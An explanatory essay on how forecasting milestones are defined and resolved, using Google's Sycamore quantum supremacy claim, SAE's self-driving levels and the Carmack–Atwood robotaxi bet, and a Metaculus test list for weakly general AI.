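$$\frac{10{,}000\ \text{years}}{200\ \text{s}} \approx \frac{3.16\times10^{11}\ \text{s}}{200\ \text{s}} \approx 1.6\ \text{billion}, \qquad \frac{2.5\ \text{days}}{200\ \text{s}} = \frac{216{,}000\ \text{s}}{200\ \text{s}} = 1{,}080$$

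The companies did not dispute the 200 seconds. The difference of more than a millionfold came from what each let the classical computer use.

The simplest way to simulate a quantum circuit is to store every amplitude and update the list gate by gate. At 8 bytes per amplitude, 53 qubits need $2^{53}\times 8 = 2^{56}$ bytes, or 64 pebibytes (PiB), more than Summit's working memory could hold. Google assumed a method that uses less memory but takes far longer. *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits* (Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues, 2019) noted that Summit also had 250 PiB of disk.

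Their plan was to divide the list of amplitudes into 256 slices, run the early gates on each slice in memory and write the results to disk. For each later stretch of the circuit, Summit would read the slices back one at a time, apply as many gates as possible before it needed data from elsewhere, and write them out again. Disks are slow, so the planners arranged the gates to need only five disk transfers per slice. Even so, reading and writing would take 74% of the 2.55 days, and arithmetic only 6.5%. They did not run the simulation. (The result depends on the resources people allow, much as an AI model's benchmark score depends on its harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and repeated attempts.)

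IBM's *On “quantum supremacy”* concluded that the threshold "has not been met", because Preskill's term originally described things that classical computers can't do. This reading fits Preskill's words, since if Summit could finish in under a week, the task wasn't beyond what ordinary computers could achieve. But, as Wong's point implies, nothing would ever qualify if the classical computer had unlimited time, so a usable definition needs a time limit. On IBM's figures, Google had reached the milestone if "infeasible" means more than a day on the best supercomputer, but not if it means more than a week.

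Aaronson thought that IBM's analysis was basically right but that Google had still achieved quantum supremacy, because even by IBM's estimate the quantum chip was about a thousand times faster. Aaronson also compared the number of operations, estimating about 5 billion quantum gates against $2\times10^{20}$ classical steps, a ratio of 40 billion. More importantly, the disk method would stop working if the chip grew slightly. Storing the amplitudes takes 128 PiB at 54 qubits and 256 PiB at 55, which is more than Summit had. At 60 qubits the method would need 33 Summits.

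The mathematician Greg Kuperberg, whom Aaronson quotes, found it reassuring that the chip and classical computers were closely matched. A classical computer that can only just simulate the chip can also check its output, and Kuperberg thought a demonstration that could be checked was about as convincing as a larger one that couldn't. *Superconducting Qubits* put the speedup at three to nine orders of magnitude, depending on the classical assumptions, and still called the experiment a watershed. Both ends of that range met the review's definition.

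### From 10,000 years to six seconds

Researchers then worked on classical simulation for five years. The table lists some of the main steps, mostly taken from LaRose's history. The times are for about a million samples, except in the last row and in IBM's exact simulation.

| Date | Classical computer | Time | Run or estimated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Summit, Google's method | 10,000 years | Estimated |
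| October 2019 | Summit with disk storage, IBM's method | 2.5 days | Estimated |
| February 2020 | Summit, improved tensor networks | 195 days | Estimated |
| March 2021 | 60 graphics processors | 5 days | Run, with correlated samples |
| November 2021 | 512 graphics processors | 15 hours | Run |
| April 2023 | Frontier supercomputer | 6 seconds | Estimated |
| June 2024 | 1,432 graphics processors | 86 seconds, for 3 million samples | Run |

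Most of these methods use *tensor networks*. They represent each gate as a small table of numbers and combine the tables until only the desired probabilities remain. The order of combination enormously affects how much computation is needed, and much of the progress came from finding better orders.

*Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits* (Pan and Zhang, 2021) reported an XEB score of 0.739, far above Sycamore's, but its samples weren't independent because they shared many of the same bits. In November 2021, Pan, Zhang and a colleague fixed this by taking advantage of Sycamore's noise. Sycamore's output was only 0.2% accurate, so the simulation didn't need to be exact either. They cut eight connections in the simulation's network. Each cut halved the accuracy but reduced the computation needed. The final accuracy was $1/2^8$, or about 0.4%, which was still higher than Sycamore's.

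The six-second figure comes from Google's own team. Morvan, Villalonga and colleagues (2023) list it in *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling*, in a table estimating the computation needed to simulate several experiments. *Nature* published the paper in 2024, so people often give that date. The team counted about $2\times10^{17}$ arithmetic steps for a million samples and assumed that Frontier would run at 20% of its theoretical peak, but nobody timed such a run. On this estimate, Frontier would be 33 times as fast as Sycamore. Frontier's peak speed is only four or five times Summit's, so nearly all of the fall from 10,000 years to six seconds came from better algorithms.

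*Leapfrogging Sycamore* (2024) reports an actual classical run that beat Sycamore, producing three million samples in 86.4 seconds. The "7×" in its full title is based on Sycamore needing 200 seconds per million samples, or 600 seconds in all. Aaronson had estimated that Sycamore took about 40 microseconds per sample. At that rate it would need about 120 seconds, and the classical run would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

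Someone might dispute that this was a defeat, for two reasons. The classical team selected samples that would raise the XEB score, so it matched Sycamore more clearly on the test than on the sampling itself. It also used 13.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity, compared with an estimated 4.3 for cooling Sycamore, so the quantum computer would have won if the milestone had been defined by energy instead of time.

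Resolution also depends on whether the criteria accept estimated classical runtimes or only completed runs. LaRose considers IBM's estimate of 2.5 days unsubstantiated because nobody has carried out the simulation. If only completed runs count, neither that estimate nor Google's estimate of six seconds affects the answer. But Google's original estimate of 10,000 years is also excluded, and an experiment designed to be beyond the reach of classical computers could not show its advantage by timing one to completion.

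### Whether a milestone can be lost

Aaronson compared quantum supremacy to eradicating measles. People could achieve it, lose it for a while when classical computing improves, and then achieve it again. A fusion gain result can't be lost this way, because no later invention will change how much laser light hit the target in December 2022.

Let $q$ be the time the quantum computer took, and let $c(t)$ be the shortest classical time that anyone knows how to achieve at date $t$. A *dated milestone* compares them on the day of the claim, $t_0$, and a *standing milestone* requires the advantage to last until some later date $T$:

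$$\text{dated: } q < c(t_0) \qquad\qquad \text{standing: } q < c(t)\ \text{ for every } t \text{ from } t_0 \text{ to } T$$

Known methods don't normally disappear, so $c(t)$ can fall but not rise. The standing condition therefore reduces to $q < c(T)$, and an adjudicator only has to check the last day.

Sycamore met the dated condition in October 2019 whether the baseline was 10,000 years or 2.5 days. If only completed classical runs count, it also met a standing condition that had to hold until the end of 2021, when the best classical time was 15 hours, but not one that had to hold until the end of 2024. LaRose defines a *weak refutation* as evidence that a better algorithm could match the experiment on a classical computer people can reasonably expect to build, and a *refutation* as a classical run that is faster than the quantum one. By these definitions, Sycamore's claim was weakly refuted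 after two years and refuted after less than five.

The 2017 wording, "any classical computer", gives yet another answer. The algorithms of 2021 would have worked in 2019 if someone had thought of them, so a large enough classical computer could have done the task all along. Under that wording, Google never reached the milestone, and a Yes in 2019 would have been a mistake that no adjudicator could have known about.

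The question "Does any quantum computer hold an advantage?" could have stayed at Yes when the 2024 run overtook Sycamore, even as "Does Sycamore's 2019 advantage still hold?" changed to No. Google had by then repeated the experiment with 67 and 70 qubits. Morvan and colleagues estimated that Frontier would need 50 years for the 70-qubit version. For the 67-qubit version, they also considered using all of the machine's disk storage, as IBM had done in 2019, and estimated 12 years even with unrealistically fast data transfer. LaRose still listed both experiments as unrefuted in December 2024.

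A forecast of a dated milestone depends mostly on quantum hardware, but a forecast of a standing one also depends on how clever classical programmers will be, and their record is good. LaRose lists 11 claims of advantage made between 2019 and early 2024. By the end of 2024, two had met refutations, four weak refutations and two lesser challenges, while three remained intact. All six claims from before 2023 had met at least a challenge. The three survivors were among the five newest, so there had been less time to challenge them.

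### Later claims, and the demand for a checkable answer

One of the refuted claims came from IBM, which in June 2023 reported accurate results from a 127-qubit processor on a problem too large for brute-force simulation. *IBM Quantum advantage* (2026), from the newsletter Quantum Pirates, reports that other researchers reproduced the results on a laptop within weeks. The four weakly refuted claims all used photons. The first of these, from the University of Science and Technology of China in 2020, reported an advantage of $10^{14}$, but its machine could run only one experiment without hardware changes. A definition also has to specify whether such a machine counts as a computer.

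D-Wave, a Canadian company, builds *quantum annealers*, which let many linked qubits evolve together instead of running a sequence of gates. In March 2024 it posted a claim to have simulated magnetic materials beyond the reach of classical computers, and it published the claim in *Science* a year later. LaRose described the claim as unrefuted at the end of 2024. *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* (Hernández, August 2026) reported that a classical calculation was more accurate than a quantum annealer for some Ising spin glasses, which are models of disordered magnets. A result about some cases could count against a broad claim without overturning all of it. Standing criteria should therefore specify whether one case matched by a classical computer is enough to resolve a question No.

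Accuracy is harder to compare than speed because it requires knowing the right answer. Starr (2026) explains in *Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't* that checking a quantum computer's results can require calculations that are too hard for classical machines. Recent experiments have tried to avoid this problem. In October 2025 Google announced Quantum Echoes, an algorithm that ran on its Willow chip about 13,000 times faster than Google estimated a supercomputer could run it. The algorithm outputs a measurable quantity instead of a list of random strings, so a second quantum computer of similar quality could check the result by repeating the measurement. Preskill had suggested this kind of check in 2012.

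IBM and its partners announced three more claims of quantum advantage on 30 July 2026. IBM (2026) gave two criteria for quantum advantage. The computation must be beyond leading classical simulation methods, and there must be grounds to trust the result. The first criterion is looser than the standard IBM had applied to Google, because a computation can be beyond the leading methods and still be possible on a classical computer. The second is stricter than anything in Preskill's definition.

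The experiment with the University of Chicago has the most direct check. The researchers first ran a circuit of Clifford gates, a restricted set that classical computers can simulate easily, and confirmed that the chip's output was correct. They then added 468 gates of another type, which made the circuit hard to simulate but left its built-in error checks working. Discarding the runs in which those checks found an error let them certify a fidelity of at least 0.284 with 95% confidence. Google had inferred Sycamore's fidelity of 0.002 from other circuits. The 0.284 figure applies only to the runs the researchers kept, which seems fair for a sampling task if the reported time includes the discarded runs.

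The other two claims concern physical quantities in simulated materials, on up to 74 qubits. According to IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, the leading classical methods disagreed with one another on the hardest cases, while the quantum results agreed across different noise levels. In one of the experiments, the quantum results also agreed across different methods of error mitigation, which estimates the effect of noise and cancels it out, and partly agreed with results from another company's hardware. This is reasonable evidence, but a better classical method could show that the quantum answers were wrong as well as slow, a risk that Sycamore's claim did not carry.

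Jay Gambetta, IBM's director of research, said, "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era." In its more careful technical account, IBM acknowledged that announcing an advantage "does not close the case". Its partner Algorithmiq told StorageReview that its result had "withstood open challenge for eight months and counting", wording that fits a milestone that still stands.

The challenge takes place on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public website. Algorithmiq's *Quantum computers model complexity of materials in significant step towards quantum advantage* (2025) announced it on 12 November 2025. Researchers post the circuits and results of a quantum experiment, and anyone can submit a classical calculation that matches or beats those results. IBM reports 30 submissions so far. The tracker's *Benchmarking quantum advantage* defines "active candidates" as problems where quantum methods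 are credible contenders and reliable classical benchmarks "have yet to catch up".

A forecasting question could use that status, for example by asking whether a named experiment will still be an active candidate on 31 December 2028. The adjudicator would then not have to judge rival simulations. But the question writer should read the tracker's entries as well as its rules. The Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* page requires provable error bars for measurements of physical quantities, yet one 49-qubit entry by IBM, Algorithmiq and the Flatiron Institute gives a value of 0.649 and lists both its upper and lower bounds as "N/A". That entry would count if the question required only a listing on the tracker, but not if it also required provable error bars.

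## Self-driving levels and the conditions a car must handle

A driverless taxi that drives well in Phoenix on a dry afternoon might be unable to handle a snowy road in Vermont. Whether it counts as fully self-driving depends on which conditions the definition includes. Carmakers, lawmakers and bettors often take their definition from J3016, a standard that SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in 2014. A later version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 for none to 5 for full. It is much more detailed than Preskill's definition of quantum supremacy, but people with $10,000 at stake could still disagree about whether a car meets it.

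### How J3016 works

A self-driving level describes a feature rather than a whole car, so one car can offer a Level 2 motorway cruising feature and a Level 4 automatic parking feature. The level depends on who does the driving, who takes over when something goes wrong, and whether the feature works only in certain conditions.

SAE calls all the real-time work of driving the *dynamic driving task*. This includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving.

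The *fallback* is the response when equipment fails or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle. Either a person takes over, or the system brings the car to a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition. A driverless car in a city centre might turn on its hazard lights, park at the roadside and call for help.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the maker designed the feature to work in, including places, road types, speeds, weather and times of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

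| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
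| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat can stop watching the road but has to take over when the system alerts them to do so. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. At Level 4, that person can go to sleep. A system that can park the car safely in most emergencies but sometimes needs a person is still Level 3.

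### Where Level 4 ends and Level 5 begins

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the last column of the table. "Unlimited" means that a Level 5 car has to work throughout "its region of the world", wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary car. SAE lists white-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice as conditions that a driver may be unable to manage. A Level 5 car that meets one of these can pull over and wait.

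Let $D$ be the conditions that the maker designed the car to handle, and $H$ the conditions in its region that a typically skilled driver could handle. Level 5 requires

$$H \subseteq D$$

so one design limit inside $H$, such as no driving at night, is enough to make a feature Level 4.

The boundary of $H$ is a matter of judgment. Drivers in Minnesota and Florida would probably disagree about how much snow a typical driver can reasonably manage. SAE doesn't define a "region of the world", but it gives the example of a car that can drive on every road in the United States and stops at the Canadian border for legal or business reasons. That car can still be Level 5, because the border does not reflect a technical limit. Whether a limit rules out Level 5 therefore depends on the reason for it, which outsiders often can't see. A robotaxi company might keep its cars inside a city because the cars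 can't handle country lanes, or because the company has no depots elsewhere.

### Levels record what the maker intended

SAE describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured". It says no complete set of tests for a feature's level is possible in practice, so the level reflects the maker's design intent, usually informed by development and testing. A Level 5 feature does not automatically become Level 4 when it encounters a road it can't drive. A prototype robotaxi can be Level 4 even with a test driver behind the wheel, ready to intervene.

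*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on the website NewlyPossible, calls a stated level and operational design domain a promise to the public. The comparison is useful because a car can fail to perform as promised while its stated level and domain stay the same.

"Level 5" is a weak resolution criterion on its own because the level comes from a company's description of its own product. Target gain in laser fusion, by contrast, is calculated from two measured energies. An optimistic company's Level 5 car could perform worse than a cautious company's Level 4 car. A forecasting question about performance therefore needs a measurable condition, such as a number of trips through a Chicago winter without anyone taking over.

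### Categories that people read as a ladder

The levels run from 0 to 5 and the system does more at each one, so people tend to read them as stages of progress. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, has criticised this reading for years. In a 2022 post, Koopman objected to carmakers, including Ford, presenting their plans as a climb from Level 2 to 3 to 4. Koopman (2024) writes in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* that the levels "were never intended to be a deployment path".

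Koopman is mainly worried about safety. A safe Level 3 system has to recognise almost every situation it can't handle and keep the car safe until the driver responds, which makes the step up from Level 2 bigger than it sounds. Carmakers have started to advertise "Level 2+" features, which can turn at junctions but still need constant supervision. People are bad at watching a machine for hours when it rarely makes a mistake. Koopman wants regulators to define Level 2+ and treat it like Level 3.

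In J3016, SAE states that its levels name categories and do not rank them by merit, sophistication or order of arrival, though some people use them as a ladder. SAE also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5, because they would blur the division of work between person and machine. It gives the example of driverless airport shuttles, which have run on enclosed courses at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 car that can drive on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

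Koopman and SAE agree on what the standard means. But SAE is partly responsible for the misreading. It chose the numbers, and in its own history of the standard it credits the committee with describing "a step-wise progression through the levels".

Forecasters can go badly wrong if they treat the levels as successive stages of progress. A Level 4 vehicle first carried passengers several decades ago, so it makes no sense to forecast when one will. Products can also improve a great deal without changing level. A basic system that keeps a car in its lane at a steady speed is Level 2, and so is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Koopman calls the "poster child" for Level 2+.

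### The bet between Carmack and Atwood

John Carmack, a programmer best known for the video game *Doom*, has a bet about Level 5 with Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the programming website Stack Overflow. According to Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if, by 1 January 2030, "completely autonomous self-driving cars" that meet J3016's Level 5 are "commercially available for passenger use in major cities". The loser will give $10,000, with an optional adjustment for inflation, to a charity of the winner's choice.

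The two added a gloss. "Completely autonomous", which they attribute to SAE's definition, means that the car performs "all driving tasks under all conditions", except in natural disasters or emergencies. If $A$ is the set of all driving conditions and $X$ the set of natural disasters and emergencies, the gloss requires

$$A \setminus X \subseteq D$$

This condition differs from SAE's, and each is stricter in some cases. The gloss requires the car to drive on glare ice on an ordinary January morning, because that is not a natural disaster, while J3016 lets the car wait. J3016 requires a Level 5 car to be able to follow a police diversion around a burning lorry, because a typical driver would. The gloss might let the car give up there, because the fire is an emergency.

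Where J3016 and the gloss conflict, J3016 should probably prevail, since the gloss is meant to explain it. Some AI bets have a panel to settle such disputes, but the published terms of this one don't name a judge, so Carmack and Atwood would have to settle the point themselves.

The other terms are loosely defined. "Major cities" means "any of" the ten most populous in the United States, so one city may be enough, although the plural suggests at least two. "Commercially available" seems to include taxi rides as well as cars for sale, because the explanation describes a passenger who gets in and selects a destination.

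### Three cars that might decide it

A driverless taxi that stays inside a few mapped cities is Level 4, not Level 5, because it only works within a fixed area. SAE gives such a taxi service as an example of Level 4, and says it is incorrect to describe a slow vehicle confined to a city centre as "fully automated". It reasons, sensibly, that somebody who can't drive would still be unable to reach places that a driver could. Relying on maps doesn't rule out Level 5, since SAE's own example of a Level 5 vehicle drives on all the mapped roads in the United States that a person could navigate.

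Carmack has not already won, even though Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries passengers without a driver in at least six of the ten largest American cities (Los Angeles, Houston, Phoenix, San Antonio, San Diego and Dallas). The phrase "in major cities" covers only where people must be able to get the car, which must still be able to drive everywhere Level 5 requires. Carmack could argue that only business reasons keep a taxi inside a city. SAE sets no minimum size for an area limited for business reasons, but the car would still have to be capable of driving everywhere else in its region.

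Suppose a car pulls over in heavy snow in Chicago and waits. If the snow would have stopped a typical driver too, the car can be Level 5. If other drivers were getting through but the maker designed the car to stop in such snow, it is Level 4. If the maker designed it to keep going and it failed that day, it can still be Level 5, because one failure doesn't change what the car was designed to do. A bystander couldn't tell a designed stop from a failure. Under the gloss, the car doesn't qualify unless the snow counts as a natural disaster or an emergency. Some American cities declare "snow emergencies", and such a declaration might be enough to excuse the stop.

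The last car gets help from remote staff. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), from SAE International, reports that the 2021 revision added terms for remote support. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. This is *remote assistance*, and it doesn't affect the level, because the system still does all the driving. If the employee steers or brakes in real time, that is *remote driving*, which SAE does not count as automation. A feature that relies even occasionally on a remote person for the fallback is Level 3. However, a car can still be Level 4 if staff drive it back to its depot after it has parked itself safely.

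Such help is common. Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 remote-assistance stops between July and September 2026, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is about 4 for every 100 rides. But nearly half the miles had no passenger aboard. At 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles and an average ride of 4.25 miles, a passenger would experience about

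$$4.25 \times \frac{4.9}{1{,}000} \approx 0.02$$

stops per ride, or 2 for every 100 rides, if stops are equally likely with and without passengers. The gloss says that the journey must require "zero human attention or interaction". The sentence before it is about the passenger, so it probably doesn't apply to staff. If it does, even 2 stops per 100 rides is too many.

### Old forecasts and the robotaxis of late 2026

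In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, forecast a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year. The forecast was still unmet in November 2022, when Koopman joked about Tesla celebrating its anniversaries. James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor aboard by late July 2026, and more than a million by 3 September. That total came six years after Musk's deadline and counted miles, whereas he had forecast a million cars. In October Tesla had 34 cars to cover its Houston service area, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*.

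Counting customers' own cars would not make the forecast true. Tesla still classes Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as Level 2, and drivers must watch the road at all times, according to the Chinese motoring commentary *特斯拉获L4级自动驾驶认证，技术真的达到标准了吗？* (驾驶美学, 2026).

Pessimistic assumptions also became outdated quickly. In the same 2022 post, written after the robotaxi developer Argo AI closed, Koopman asked readers to suppose that robotaxis would remain a novelty in a couple of cities for some time. Less than four years later, in September 2026, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard.

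*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by 2 September. A day earlier, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) had counted 13 metropolitan areas after the same expansion, so a question about "14 cities" could have resolved differently depending on whether it counted cities or metropolitan areas. Herger also cited Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) calls its rides "fully autonomous", but they fit SAE's description of Level 4.

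Waymo's service area keeps growing, and in late October the company was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). The range of conditions can also shrink, as it did earlier in the year when Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months. It restored access only gradually from the end of July. The answer to a question about driverless freeway rides could have changed from Yes to No and back while the service remained Level 4.

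Tesla started a robotaxi service without safety monitors in the cars in Fort Worth on 2 November, its seventh such city. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) lists the others as Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. In Austin, Tesla also runs the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla has declared the Cybercab Level 4 for its own fleet in Texas, where state law lets operators declare the level themselves. According to 驾驶美学, the US road safety regulator is reviewing about 1,000 vehicles for compliance with federal safety standards and had found no violation by early December.

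*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, questions the Level 4 claim because federal crash reports describe five interventions by remote operators. Under J3016, when staff intervened matters more than how often. The cars can be Level 4 if they had already stopped safely before staff moved them, but they are Level 3 if the design relies on staff to take over when the system can't cope.

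In its newest forecast, made in October, Tesla suggested that customers might receive Cybercabs by the end of 2026. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, objected that buyers would not be able to use them. A forecasting question that required only delivery could resolve Yes even if buyers could not use the cars.

The main Chinese operators are expanding at home and abroad. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and operated across more than 1,000 square kilometres of Guangzhou, according to DoNews' *小马智行Q3 Robotaxi收入同比增165.4%，加速扩大海内外城市覆盖与车队规模*. It was increasing its fully driverless fleet in China's largest cities and had begun driverless tests with passengers in Croatia. *Pony.ai’s autonomous-driving distance tops 100m km as China scales up L4 commercialization* (Ma, 2026) describes the company's technology as Level 4. WeRide earned more than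 90% of its robotaxi revenue outside China in the third quarter, according to *WeRide steigert den Umsatz auf 321,5 Mio. Yuan* (Dobler, 2026). The companies can't be ranked on these figures, because Pony.ai's is a fleet size, WeRide's is a share of revenue, Tesla's is a number of miles and Waymo's is a number of rides.

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, uses different levels of supervision in different cities. In August its cars began carrying Uber passengers in Dubai with no driver, as Leggett (2026) reported in *Uber launches Baidu’s fully driverless Apollo Go in Dubai*. Its London trials, which started in July, have safety staff aboard. Baidu and its partner Lyft aim to run there without safety staff during 2027 (EconoTimes, *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London*, 2026), but public rides need regulatory approval. A forecast of driverless rides in London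 by the end of 2027 could therefore resolve false even if the cars are ready.

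## Artificial general intelligence defined by a list of tests

AGI has no published standard like the one for self-driving cars, and no physical measurement like the energy ratio used for laser fusion. Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that people in the technology industry still could not agree on what the term means. Forecasters have mostly dealt with this by writing a list of tests, each a proxy for some part of human ability. A list is easier to check than a phrase like "the full range of human mental abilities". But if a machine has to pass every test, the date when the forecast resolves true depends on the hardest or oddest one.

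### Four tests and one system

A well-known list comes from a Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which had drawn about 1,800 forecasters by July 2026. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its full text. The question requires "a single unified software system" that can do four things:

- It can reliably pass a Turing test as hard as the one for the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges exchanged typed messages with programs and people and tried to tell which was which.
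- It can score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the WinoGrande collection. These are sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to.
- It can reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. It must work from images of the exam pages alone, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
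- It can learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The author called all of these easy for a typical college-educated person, which seems generous about the Atari game.

"Unified" means that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays a game. This clause rules out a combination of four specialised programs. Without it, passing the tests would be little evidence of generality, because different teams could build a separate program for each test.

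The question resolves when somebody demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or when developers make a "confident credible statement" that their existing system could meet them. If people disagree, the author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The resolution date is then the day somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, which may be long before the vote.

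### What models have shown on the first three tests

The Loebner contest last ran in 2019 and never awarded its silver medal, so an adjudicator has to work out what would have won it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, in which judges held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without those instructions. A program that fools most judges would probably have won the silver medal, but some Loebner rounds lasted 25 minutes, and a program that fools judges for five minutes might not fool them for that long.

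The Winograd result depends on which collection of sentences counts. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original schemas but only about 78% on WinoGrande, which leaves out sentences that a program could solve from word associations. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023. Google's ST-MoE had already scored 96% in 2022 after training on WinoGrande's practice examples, which the criterion allows. ST-MoE therefore met this test as written, but it is a language model and cannot play Atari games.

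GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, which OpenAI put at about the 89th percentile. OpenAI gave it the questions as text and added images only where a question needed them, so that run did not meet the requirement to use page images alone. Newer models routinely read photographed pages. The limit on SAT papers in the training data is a bigger obstacle. Past papers are widely available online, so a model trained on much of the internet was probably trained on more than ten of them. Outsiders can't check, because developers rarely publish their training data. Read literally, the test may therefore exclude almost every large language model for a reason unrelated to mathematical ability. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, so it could almost certainly do SAT mathematics.

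| Test | Evidence | Exact terms met? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, Loebner Silver type | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025 | Probably, unless longer conversations are necessary |
| Winograd schemas at 90% | ST-MoE scored 96% on WinoGrande in 2022 | Yes |
| SAT mathematics at the 75th percentile | GPT-4 scored at about the 89th percentile in 2023 | Unclear, because of the image and training-data limits |
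| *Montezuma's Revenge*, all 24 rooms | GPT-6 Astra played three levels in September 2026 | Unclear |

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, posted a similar tally in February 2026. Blockchain News reported that he credited different models with passing different tests, starting with GPT-3. The tally fairly summarizes the field's progress, but the question requires one system to pass all four tests, so passes spread across different models do not satisfy it.

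### Astra and the 24 rooms

*Montezuma's Revenge* sends an explorer through an underground pyramid to collect keys and dodge skulls. It became a famous problem in AI because the player scores nothing until after a long series of correct moves, so a program that learns by trial and error gets almost no feedback. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is

$$100 \times 3{,}600 \times 60 = 21.6\ \text{million frames}$$

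In 2018 OpenAI built a specialised program that explored most or all of the rooms, but it trained on about two billion frames, some 90 times as many as the 100-hour limit allowed. The limit therefore excluded the methods that worked when the author wrote the question.

Astra, a general-purpose model that can also operate a computer, played three levels of the game in September 2026, pausing often to reason. The person who ran the experiment doubted that it met the question's detailed criteria.

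That doubt is reasonable because the criterion counts rooms, not levels, and a player can finish a level without entering every room. To judge Astra's three levels of play, an adjudicator would need a list of the rooms it visited. The adjudicator would also need to know whether the harness gave Astra only the picture on the screen and the usual joystick moves. A harness that also reported the explorer's coordinates would break the rule about visual input.

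The pauses make it unclear whether playing time should include the time the model spends thinking. Notebookcheck reports that when Astra completed the puzzle game *Portal*, the game froze each time the model needed to think. The finished video is about two hours long, while the raw footage runs to roughly 24 hours. A similar run of *Montezuma's Revenge* would be well under 100 hours by either count, but it might not count as "real-time play", because a skull that stops moving while the player thinks is much less dangerous.

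The criterion seems best read as counting only the time on the game's own clock. It refers to the "equivalent" of 100 hours, presumably because researchers train Atari programs on simulators that run much faster than the original machine. If a program may play faster than real time, there seems to be no reason to forbid it from playing slower, and nothing in the criterion tests reaction speed. But a sceptic could fairly reply that human players can't stop the game in the middle of a move to decide what to do next.

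"Learn" is also ambiguous. Walkthroughs of the game have been online for decades, and Astra may have read several. The wording limits earlier exposure to SAT exams but not to the game, so a model that already knows the map can qualify. It would still have shown less of the ability that made researchers care about the game, finding a way through an unknown place with almost no reward.

Even a flawless run would settle only one of the four tests for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents one model for computer use, browsing, software engineering and science, so Astra should easily meet the "unified" clause. There is less evidence for the Turing test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence, but for Turing's imitation game it found only evidence from earlier GPT models. Somebody would have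 to run that test on Astra, or OpenAI would have to state that Astra could pass. Neither would be hard, but OpenAI has little to gain from settling a forecasting question.

Metaculus still listed the question as open on 26 July 2026, before Astra's run, with a median forecast of 3 September 2027. The question appears not to have resolved since the run. If adjudicators later decide that Astra qualified, they could backdate the resolution to September 2026, a year before that median.

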